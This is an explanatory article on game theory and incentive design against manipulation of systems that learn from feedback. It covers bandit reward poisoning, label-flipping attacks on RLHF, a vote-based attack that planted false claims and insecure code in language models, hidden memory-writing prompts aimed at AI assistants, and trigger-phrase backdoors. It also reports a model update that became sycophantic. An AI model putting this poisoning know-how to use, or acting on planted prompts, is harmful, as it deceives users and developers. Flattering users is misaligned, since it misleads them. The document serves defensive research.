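# Game theory and incentive design against the manipulation of AI systems that learn from feedback

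## Learning from feedback that others have reason to falsify

Many AI systems learn from signals that outsiders supply, such as star ratings, clicks, votes, prices, or a choice between two draft answers. Whoever supplies a signal can falsify it. Researchers in machine learning and economics study the resulting contest with game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. They work out how much false feedback it takes to redirect a system and what that costs, and they look for payments, audits, voting rules and limits on influence under which nobody gains by lying.

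A company that sells invoicing software may want a chatbot to recommend its product. If the chatbot's developer retrains it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the company can try to influence it without access to the training data or the ability to write the chatbot's answers. Its staff can open ordinary accounts, ask which invoicing tool a freelancer should buy, and upvote every answer that names theirs. This fails if the chatbot never names the product. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around that problem, in which the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one answer on heads and another on tails, then upvotes the answer the attacker wants. After training on a few hundred such votes mixed with ordinary ratings, models of about seven billion parameters repeated the planted claims when asked plain questions that did not mention a coin.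 The study simulated the votes instead of casting them on a commercial product, so it shows a weakness in the training method but not how much a developer's filters would catch.

The motive is easier to document. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 prompts hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses, and each told the reader's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. Free tools had reduced the work to installing a plug-in. The buttons wrote to an assistant's memory, not to anyone's training data, so they show that sellers want to influence AI assistants and can try to do so at little expense, but they are not evidence about votes.

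### The learning loop

A system that learns from feedback repeatedly acts, receives feedback, and updates its behaviour. The *learner* is the algorithm that updates the behaviour. An *attacker* is anyone who supplies or alters feedback to change what the learner does.

The simplest version of learning from feedback is the multi-armed bandit problem. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) explains that the name comes from slot machines, the "one-armed bandits" that took a gambler's money at the pull of a lever. The learner has several arms of unknown quality, pulls one in each round, and receives only that arm's payoff. An arm might be an advertisement, a restaurant or the product a chatbot names. Because untried arms yield no information, the learner has to balance exploring the arms against collecting reward.

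Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a common way to estimate the missing payoffs. The learner picks an arm at random, favouring arms that have done well. It divides the payoff it receives by the probability with which it picked that arm, and records a zero for every other arm. A rating of 1 on an arm picked with probability 0.1 thus counts as 10. Averaged over the random picks, these estimates equal the true payoffs. But a false rating on such an arm is also multiplied by ten, which benefits a seller whose product the learner rarely shows.

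Reinforcement learning adds *states*, the circumstances in which the learner acts and which its own actions change. A move that earns nothing now may lead somewhere profitable. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step replaces it with

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

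Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who sits between the world and the learner and changes $r$ to $r+\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a $\delta$ of −1 makes the new estimate 0.1 lower than it would otherwise be, and that estimate is then used to update the values of states that lead to this one. In their example, a chatbot compliments a hostile user, who replies with anger that the system interprets as a negative reward.

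Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people rate higher. In a common version, raters choose between two answers, and the developer assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are hidden quality scores. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of comparisons. The developer finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Some newer methods, including both that Hillel and colleagues attacked, skip the scoring step and train the model directly on the raters' choices.

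Honest votes can mislead a learner too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward signal. The model became markedly sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the votes sometimes favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes, probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The users had voted honestly, but the developer had measured their approval when it wanted something else, and honest voting cannot correct that.

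These loops can run fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours. An attacker could find out within a day whether a trick works on such a system. But Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress despite noise, and large batches dilute each user's influence.

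To judge a learner, theorists compare it with the best single action it could have stuck to. Let $u_t(a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ the action the learner took. After $n$ rounds its *regret* per round is

$$R_n = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\bigr).$$

Suppose a learner chooses between two products over four rounds. Product A would earn ratings of 1, 1, 0, 1 and product B would earn 0, 1, 1, 0. If the learner alternates between them, starting with A, its ratings total 2. Choosing A every time would have earned 3, so the regret is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25.

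A *no-regret* learner drives this average to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs are. A predictable rule cannot do this, because an opponent who knows the next choice can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the average regret never falls below one half. Randomising avoids this. Hartline derives a bound of $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ for one randomised method, exponential weights, when the learner has $k$ actions, payoffs are between 0 and $h$, and the learner sees every action's payoff after each of $n$ rounds. With two actions, payoffs up to 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017.

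A no-regret guarantee applies only to the payoffs the learner observes. If a seller inflates its ratings, the learner can have no regret by the reported ratings but substantial regret by the true ones. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) therefore measures regret against true rewards. Low regret also doesn't protect the learner from an opponent who plans around its update rule. That requires low swap regret, a stricter measure that checks, for each action separately, whether the learner would have done better by replacing it with another.

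### Players, payoffs and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. The *players* are the parties who choose, and their *payoffs* are numbers that express how much each values an outcome. Suppose two equally good sellers, A and B, compete for a chatbot's recommendations, which are worth 100 a month in total. Fake ratings cost 10. If both sellers buy them or neither does, they split the business evenly. If only one does, that seller gets business worth 80. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

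| | B stays honest | B fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A fakes** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

A *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. If B stays honest, A's best response is to fake, because A earns 70 by faking and 50 by staying honest. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Here, both sellers fake in equilibrium. Each earns 40 and neither gains by stopping alone, although each would earn 50 if neither faked.

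Feng and colleagues proved something similar for UCB, a widely used bandit algorithm that ranks arms by average reward plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Whatever its rivals do, a seller with a fixed budget for inflating its own rewards does best to spend all of it the first time the algorithm picks its arm, because the inflation then raises the arm's average from the start.

In a *Stackelberg game* one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. For example, the platform announces that only verified buyers may rate, and the sellers then decide whether faking is still worthwhile. If the new rule raises the price of fakes to 35, a seller earns 45 by faking and 50 by staying honest when its rival is honest, and 15 by faking and 20 by staying honest when its rival fakes, so both sellers now stay honest. A seller can also move first, by fixing its conduct and letting the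 learner adapt to it.

A *mechanism* is the rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome and any payments. Averaging the ratings is one mechanism, and taking their median is another. Mechanism design is often called "inverse game theory" because the designer starts from the outcome and searches for rules whose equilibrium produces it (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). Developers may adopt a mechanism without meaning to. An and Du cite work showing that standard preference training amounts to a voting method called the Borda count, which scores each option by its place in the voters' rankings.

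A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. Some papers, including *COBRA* (2025), require only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each participant's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. A stronger property, *strategyproofness*, makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others report.

### Error, corruption and strategy

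Feedback can be wrong because people make mistakes, because an adversary wants the learner to fail, or because someone wants a particular result. Each case requires different mathematics.

Random error is the mildest kind of error in feedback. Suppose 70% of users truly like product A, 60% like product B, and users press the wrong button in one vote out of ten, at random. The recorded approval is then 66% for A and 58% for B. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, so the learner needs more votes to detect it, but with enough votes it will still find that more users like A.

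Worst-case corruption models assume nothing about an attacker's motive and limit only the total amount of corruption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies an adversary who sees the true rewards of each round and can alter them before the learner draws its arm. The model measures each round's corruption by the largest change to any arm's reward and caps the sum over all rounds at a budget $C$. Turning a click into a non-click is a change of 1, so $C = 50$ allows 50 such rounds. One of the paper's examples is a bot that keeps triggering a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. A defence proved in this model holds against any attacker who stays within the budget, whatever their motive.

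People with their own goals may misreport their preferences strategically. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), for example, a rater may overstate a preference so that the finished model leans further towards it. People can also manipulate feedback without lying. A restaurant that gives away dishes for its first month earns sincere praise for a deal it will not keep offering.

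Feng and colleagues showed that when sellers can alter only their own rewards, the losses of three standard bandit algorithms grow at most in proportion to the sellers' total budget, once that budget exceeds the losses the algorithms would incur without manipulation. An adversary who can also lower the best arm's rewards can make the learner choose a worse arm in nearly every round with a budget that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This is because a learner lured to a bad arm keeps pulling it and sees its true rewards once the budget runs out, whereas a learner driven away from a good arm stops pulling it and gets little chance to correct the mistake.

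Choosing between the strategic and worst-case assumptions is a matter of judgement. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) defends the strategic assumption as a way to keep algorithms from being too cautious. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) drops the budget and relies on self-interest alone, because a guarantee that worsens with the budget is empty when the budget is unlimited. But this approach requires manipulators to be self-interested. Zhang and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught misogynistic and racist remarks soon after its release. It is hard to see what price or bonus would have stopped those users, so the worst-case model seems safer for people like them.

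All of this concerns feedback that changes the learner. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates *poisoning*, which happens while a model trains, from *evasion*, in which someone alters the inputs of a finished model to make it err. Doctoring a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit is evasion, and the system works as before once the sign is gone. False votes are poisoning, because their effect stays in the model after the voter has gone and reaches every user. The buttons that Microsoft found fall between the two, since the planted instruction persists, but only in the memory of the assistant whose owner clicked.

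### When manipulation pays

For an attacker who weighs gains against losses, everything so far fits into one line, the *profit condition*. Manipulation pays only if

$$\Pi = \mathbb{E}[G] - A - \mathbb{E}[P] > 0,$$

where $G$ is the gain compared with honest behaviour, $A$ is the attack cost (the money and effort needed to alter the feedback) and $P$ is the penalty. In the game of the two sellers, faking brings an extra 30 whether or not the rival fakes. It costs 10 and nobody punishes it, so $\Pi = 20$. A defender has four ways to push that figure below zero.

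The verified-buyer rule raised the cost of manipulation, so that at a price of 35, $\Pi = -5$. The learner's design can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues proved that a Q-learning system still learns the right policy if each change to a reward stays below a certain threshold. The threshold rises with the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, so an attacker must make larger changes when the rewards separate good actions widely from bad ones.

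The platform can also lower the influence of doubtful feedback. If it gives unverified ratings a quarter of their former weight, and the extra business shrinks in proportion, the gain falls to 7.5 and $\Pi$ to −2.5. However, per-account weights and caps fail when one party secretly runs many accounts, known as Sybil identities.

How well a penalty deters faking depends on its expected value. If faking gains 20, a fine of 100 with a 25% chance of detection leaves the faker with an expected loss of 5, while a 15% chance leaves an expected gain of 5. The faker breaks even at 20%. A platform that catches few fakers therefore needs a larger fine, and one whose harshest penalty is closing a free account can do little to deter them.

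Rewarding honesty reduces the gain, because $G$ counts only what the attacker earns beyond the honest payoff. A bonus of 25 that fakers forfeit cuts $G$ from 30 to 5, and $\Pi$ is again −5. The platform must pay the bonus to every honest seller and be able to tell who was honest. If the truth comes out later, as with a forecast, the platform can grade reports with a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's real belief earns the most on average. If the truth never comes out, the platform can only compare reports with one another. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments to raters often impractical and instead change how the system combines raters' answers.

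## How much false feedback it takes to redirect a learner

Checking the profit condition requires knowing the attack cost. Theorists can calculate this cost for bandit learners, and it is very small for the standard algorithms.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who, like the one in the Q-learning example, alters rewards on their way to the learner. In round $t$ the attacker sees the pulled arm and its reward, and subtracts an amount $\alpha_t$. The attack cost over $T$ rounds is

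$$A_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\alpha_t|.$$

The attacker wants the learner to pull one inferior arm, the *target*, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A flipped vote adds 1 to the sum $A_T$, and multiplying $A_T$ by the price of altering one unit gives the cost in money. If $A_T$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the cost per round falls towards zero.

### Making every other arm look worse

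Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to bring that arm's average below the target's. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The target now looks like the best arm, so the learner tries the others a few more times and then settles on the target. A learner whose regret grows with $\log T$ pulls each worse-looking arm only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker alters rewards only on those pulls. If it raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to alter them in nearly every round.

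Suppose 80% of users like one product and 50% like another, and the seller of the second is the attacker. The learner runs UCB1, the textbook version of UCB, for a million rounds. The attacker changes three out of four thumbs-up for the better product to thumbs-down, so its approval appears to be 20%. By the standard bound, UCB1 pulls an arm that looks worse by a gap $g$ at most about $8 \ln T / g^2$ times in $T$ rounds. Here $g$ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and $\ln T$ is about 13.8, so UCB1 pulls the better product at most about 1,230 times. The attacker alters an average of 0.6 votes per pull, or at most about 740 votes in total.

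Without the attack, the weaker product would have been recommended at most about 1,230 times, because the true gap is also 0.3. The seller gains roughly 997,500 recommendations and alters 0.00074 votes for each one. If altering a vote costs one dollar, the attack breaks even when a recommendation is worth about 0.07 cents. Over ten million rounds, the attack requires only about 860 altered votes, and the break-even value drops below 0.01 cents.

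The attacker can also choose how bad the rival should look:

| Apparent approval of the better product | Pulls to falsify | Altered votes per pull | Total altered votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11,050 | 0.4 | 4,420 |
| 20% | 1,230 | 0.6 | 740 |
| 0% | 440 | 0.8 | 350 |

The bigger lie is cheaper, because the number of pulls falls with the square of the gap. It is presumably also easier to notice.

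A real attacker doesn't know the arms' true average rewards, so the attack that Jun and colleagues designed uses running averages. It subtracts just enough from the rewards to keep every other arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for the chance that the target's average so far is higher than its true average, and it shrinks as the learner pulls the target more often. In one simulation against UCB, the learner pulled the target, an inferior arm, in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 times without the attack.

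The simulated rewards had no lower limit, so one enormous subtraction could stop the learner from ever choosing an arm again. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, used this to reduce the total falsification needed to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$, and proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less. Attacking ε-greedy, an algorithm that occasionally tries an arm at random, takes more. The attacker cannot prevent the random tries and has to falsify their rewards, so the total falsification must grow with $\log T$.

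Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, constructed attacks that steer any no-regret bandit algorithm to the attacker's target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total change the attacker makes to the feedback grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$.

### Ratings with a floor

A seller who buys fake reviews has less power than this. The seller can add records but cannot change those of real customers, and no rating can be lower than one star. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) models such a seller. The learner starts from a log of past ratings, the attacker adds fake records to that log before launch, and all later feedback is genuine. The paper measures the size of an attack by the number of fake records.

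If customers like the target product reasonably well, an attacker can promote it with on the order of $K \log T$ fake ratings, where $K$ is the number of products and $T$ the number of rounds. Nearly all of these fakes are bottom ratings for rival products. A product that almost everybody dislikes is much harder to promote. The attacker cannot push rivals below the lowest possible rating, so it must also post fake praise for the target, which genuine bad ratings keep diluting.

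Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and an attacker raises a worthless target's average to $\rho$. Keeping it there against $T$ genuine ratings takes about $T\rho$ fake top ratings. Pushing the rivals low enough for UCB to ignore them takes about $9\sigma^2 (K-1) \ln T / \rho^2$ fake bottom ratings, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The total is smallest when the attacker uses twice as many fake top ratings as fake bottom ratings, and it then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. With ten arms, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a history of a million records, about 124,000 would have to be fake.

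Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings with *Glitter* as the target, although only 11 of its 669 ratings were positive. UCB chose it in every round after launch. But their learner relies completely on its old log, and they leave open how much a developer would gain by discounting or auditing that log. Even so, the contrast with the 740 altered votes shows that an attacker who can edit genuine votes in transit is in a far better position than one who can only add fakes.

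### Learners whose actions have consequences

In reinforcement learning, the attacker has to change a whole policy, the rule that picks an action in every state. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to a Q-learning system's current estimates can, under mild conditions, install a chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. An attacker who ignores those estimates may need exponentially many steps.

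Some policies resist cheap attacks altogether. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for environments in which rewards and state changes depend linearly on known features of the state and action. The test searches for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

- It leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner complies.
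- It makes each of those actions better than every alternative by some margin $\epsilon$, in every state that the target policy visits.
- It stays within a limit on the size of rewards.

If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive, an attacker can impose the policy on any no-regret learner with an amount of false feedback that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes for at least one learner with no special defences.

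The search can fail, for example, when a learner assumes that ratings rise or fall steadily with the length of an answer. No such reward function puts medium-length answers strictly above both short and long ones, so false feedback cannot teach the learner to prefer them. This assumption protects the learner from that manipulation, but it would also keep the learner from discovering that users liked medium-length answers best if they really did.

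Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the method on three simulated control tasks, using features learned by a neural network. Where the test predicted that an attack would work, the attacks reached their goal in 97–100% of cases, and where it predicted failure, they failed in 88–93%. The prediction for the same task could change depending on which features the network had learned. They also describe an attack for someone who doesn't know the environment. The attacker steers the learner and takes measurements for about the first $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ episodes, then switches to fixed penalties whenever the learner departs from the target behavior. The total amount of false feedback is of order $T^{3/4}$, but the proof requires a particular family of learners and several conditions on the attacker's early estimates.

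An attacker may also want to steer several learners at once. Suppose ten platforms each run UCB1 for a million rounds on the two products from the earlier example. If they don't share data, the attacker has to manipulate each one separately, which takes about 7,400 altered votes in total. If they pool their data and learn as one, the bound applies to a single run of ten million rounds, and about 860 altered votes are enough. The number falls because platforms that pool data don't repeat one another's experiments, so the attacker has fewer results to falsify.

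### Flipping preference labels

Language models that learn from human preferences usually train on a fixed set of comparisons, so every honest comparison stays in the data even as the model's preferences shift. A bandit learner, by contrast, collects little new data on arms it has rejected.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how few labels a dishonest annotator has to flip to produce a chosen reward model. The annotator can change only which of two answers is marked as better, not the prompts or the answers themselves. The analysis covers both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the scoring step.

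The reward model scores an answer by weighting $n$ numerical features. For comparison $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features and $\theta_i$ the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. The best-fitting weights depend on the labels only through the sum $\sum_i \theta_i \phi_i$. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore train the same reward model, and an attacker who has found one set that works can look for a cheaper one. If $\theta^A_i$ are the labels of the known attack, the attacker chooses changes $\zeta_i$ to

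$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \zeta_i \phi_i = \sum_i (\theta^A_i - \theta_i)\,\phi_i,$$

with every $\theta_i + \zeta_i$ between 0 and 1. Standard software solves problems of this kind.

Suppose length is the only feature, and annotators preferred the shorter answer in each of three comparisons. The longer answer has 100 extra words in the first two comparisons and 200 in the third. Flipping the label on the third comparison changes the sum as much as flipping the labels on the other two.

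Such reductions in the number of flips require many more comparisons than features. In experiments on synthetic data, they appeared once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one. Kusaka and colleagues also applied their method to an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, where 5% is 8,040 flips, the method cut the number of flips by 20–30%, depending on the model. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons it cut the number by 8–13%, and on one of 3,820 it made no reduction.

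The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55% after the method had removed 30% of the flips, so the attack needed fewer flips partly because it achieved less. The theory also treats the features as fixed, whereas training a whole language model changes them. In that case the method still reduces the number of flips, but there is no proof that it finds the minimum. Changing a model's general style also took thousands of flips, while the few hundred votes in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues had the narrower aim of planting particular claims.

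### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

Defenders usually ask instead how much a learner can lose if someone alters its rewards by at most $C$ in total. Ordinary algorithms can lose nearly everything. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) reports that the regret of UCB-type algorithms can grow in proportion to $T$ once corruption exceeds order $\log T$. Arm elimination, a close relative of UCB that discards an arm once its average falls clearly behind, has the same weakness. An attacker who falsifies the rewards from early pulls can get the best arm discarded, and the learner never tries it again.

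A defender who knows $C$ can widen the learner's error bars to allow for the corruption, because alterations totalling $C$ can shift an average over $N$ pulls by at most $C/N$. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the learner adds $C/N$ to its usual margin of error before it discards any arm. With $C = 50$, the extra margin is 0.5 after 100 pulls and 0.05 after 1,000. The learner takes longer to settle on an arm, and the corruption adds regret of order $KC$.

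When $C$ is unknown, no single margin is right. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm, from fast and fragile to slow and robust. Each round, the learner picks a copy at random, rarely a slow one. A copy used in 1% of rounds receives, on average, 1% of the corruption. When a slow copy discards an arm, the faster copies must discard it too. The regret under attack is roughly the regret with honest feedback multiplied by $KC$.

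*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduces BARBAR, an algorithm for which corruption adds a term of order $KC$ to the honest regret instead of multiplying it, where $K$ is the number of arms and $C$ is the total corruption. BARBAR works in epochs of increasing length and never discards an arm. It estimates the gap between each arm and the best one using only data from the previous epoch, then pulls each arm a number of times proportional to one over the square of that gap. Old false feedback therefore loses its influence, and an arm that an attacker has made look bad still gets some pulls, which allow its estimate to recover.

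The factor $K$ remained because an attacker could use the whole budget in one epoch to make the next one much longer, which increased the pulls of bad arms. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the epoch lengths in advance and give the spare pulls to the current favourite, which reduces the added regret to order $C$. Earlier methods also achieved this, but they had to solve an optimisation problem in every round. When $V$ learners cooperate, corruption adds only about $C/V$ to the regret of each, so pooling data need not be a weakness if the algorithm is robust. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) achieves total regret of order $\log T + C$ for a single learner, which matches the theoretical minimum.

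The results for unknown $C$ assume that the attacker fixes each round's alterations before the learner draws its arm, whereas the attacker in the UCB1 example acts afterwards. That attacker needed only 740 in total alterations because it altered the better product's votes only when the learner chose that product. Against a learner that draws at random, an attacker who has to commit first would need to lower the better product's reward in every round. At 0.6 per round, that comes to 600,000 over a million rounds. The learner must draw at random for this to hold, because an attacker can predict UCB1's next choice and could commit first without altering any more than before.

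Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees the draw can inflict regret of order $KC$ on any algorithm. A learner that doesn't know $C$ is worse off, because if its regret is $R$ without an attack, some attack with a budget of order $R$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$. Over a million rounds, an algorithm with regret near $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$ without an attack is therefore vulnerable to an attack with a budget of some multiple of 1,000. Corrupting a faster learner takes a smaller budget, so a defender who wants more tolerance has to accept slower learning when all the feedback is honest. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes the same trade-off for learners that score actions by their features.

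*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) shows that such learners, if they know $C$, can keep regret to order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ with $d$ features, up to logarithmic factors, even when the true rewards change adversarially from round to round. No algorithm can do substantially better. Learners usually divide each payoff by the probability of choosing that action, so an attacker who sees the choice can save the whole budget for rarely chosen actions, where the division magnifies each change most. Di and Gu instead limit how far one observation can move each action's estimate. For general sets of actions, however, their method is too slow to be practical, and no fast method with the same guarantee is known.

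In reinforcement learning, a defender can also choose the policy that does best under the worst reward function consistent with the poisoned data. Suppose a developer knows that the attacker makes a target action look better than its rival by exactly 0.1 and keeps the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. The data show a reward of 0.5 for action A and 0.4 for action B. Because the gap is exactly 0.1, the true rewards could be $0.5 - x$ and $0.4 + x$ for any $x$ between 0 and 0.5. Always choosing A could therefore earn nothing, and always choosing B could earn only 0.4. Choosing each half the time earns 0.45 on average whatever $x$ is, and no other mixture guarantees as much. But an attacker who left a gap of 0.11 would escape this defence, so in practice the developer has to allow for a range of gaps and accept a weaker guarantee.

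### Why limited damage can still be profitable

A corruption bound limits the learner's loss, while the attacker's profit depends on how many rounds the attack diverts and what each is worth. If the target is worse than the best arm by a gap $g$, each diverted round adds only $g$ to the learner's loss, so a bound of $C$ on the added loss allows $C/g$ diverted rounds. Suppose 80% of users like one product and 79% like another. If an attacker alters 10,000 votes and the bound is $C = 10{,}000$, the bound would allow the attacker to divert all of a million rounds to the second product. At one dollar per altered vote, the attack would be profitable if each diverted recommendation were worth more than a cent to the attacker.

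Let $v$ be the value of a diverted round to the attacker and $c$ the cost of altering one unit. Ignoring constants and the honest part of the regret, the bound rules out a profit only if

$$v < c\,g.$$

For the products with 80% and 50% approval, if each vote costs one dollar, attacks therefore cannot be profitable when a recommendation is worth less than 30 cents. The threshold for UCB1 was 0.07 cents, so a robust algorithm raises it about 400-fold. That could be enough to protect recommendations of songs or news articles, but probably not of invoicing software, where one new customer may be worth hundreds of dollars.

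The guarantee is weaker once its constants are included. With the constants that Gupta and colleagues use in their proof, two arms, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, BARBAR's first epoch alone lasts about 18,000 rounds and spends half of them, about 9,000, on the worse arm. UCB1 needs at most 1,230 pulls of that arm in the whole run. The theorems describe how losses grow with $C$, but a developer who wants to know how large the losses are on a particular platform has to measure them.

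The same caution applies to environments that resist cheap reward poisoning. When the attack cost grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the attacker pays a roughly constant amount for each diverted episode and still profits if the episode is worth more than that. A regret bound also takes $C$ as given, but the attacker chooses $C$ and will keep buying false feedback as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. To show that an attack would lose money, a defender needs estimates of $v$, $c$, the chance of detection and the size of the fine.

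## False feedback against language models and public rankings

The calculations so far of how much false feedback an attack needs apply mostly to learners that choose from a short list of actions. A language model can produce any text, and no formula gives the number of false votes that would change its answer to a question about invoicing software. Researchers instead corrupt some of the feedback on purpose, train a model on it and test the result.

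### What a few hundred votes can change

For the coin-toss experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback, and the simulated attacker supplied the other 200. Most of the experiments used KTO, a method that trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes for individual answers.

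The attack needs a model that sometimes, but not always, gives the answer the attacker wants, because upvoting an answer that always appears teaches the model nothing new. The attacker's prompts produced that answer 68% of the time with Zephyr, 47% with Qwen 2.5 (a model of the same size) and 43% with GPT-5. This first step therefore also works on a much stronger model, although the study did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

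One planted claim described the "wag", an animal that does not exist. The test asked the model to choose between a statement about the wag's habits and a statement that there is no such animal. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included a question about the animal. Random choice would give 50%, so at 51% the model no longer favored the true statement but barely favored the false one, and even at 65% it favored the false one only moderately. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall quality would not have noticed the attack.

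The attack worked better with false financial news, such as an invented fall in share prices. The model chose the false version 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. When the attacker had only 100 votes and ordinary users had 10,000, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If they are right, an attacker would find it harder to change an answer that many honest users also rate. Hardly anybody votes on whether wags exist, but many people might vote on which invoicing tool is best, and the experiment did not test a contested question of that kind.

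The results were much weaker when the model answered open questions in its own words. This matters to a seller because customers mostly ask open questions. When asked about the invented animal or the financial news, the model returned to its original answers in every standard configuration, even with 2,000 false votes among 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes among 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers. Computer code was the exception. With the usual 200 votes, 60% of the model's programs contained a security flaw that the attacker had upvoted. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to install a new fact.

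For comparison, they also inserted false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers. The training method can therefore firmly teach a model falsehoods, and having to work through votes limited the attacker in the other experiments.

The training method also matters. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but it is far below 51–65%. They also did not test a commercial training pipeline, where votes may be only one signal among several and 200 of them could have much less effect.

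The attack takes little effort. At one minute per vote, 200 votes take between three and four hours. Under the profit condition, whether the attack is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on the gain and the chance of detection, and the experiment provides little evidence about either for a real product.

### When more training data fails to dilute an attack

The 73% result suggests that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the data. Larger experiments on training documents suggest the same. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish.

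The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

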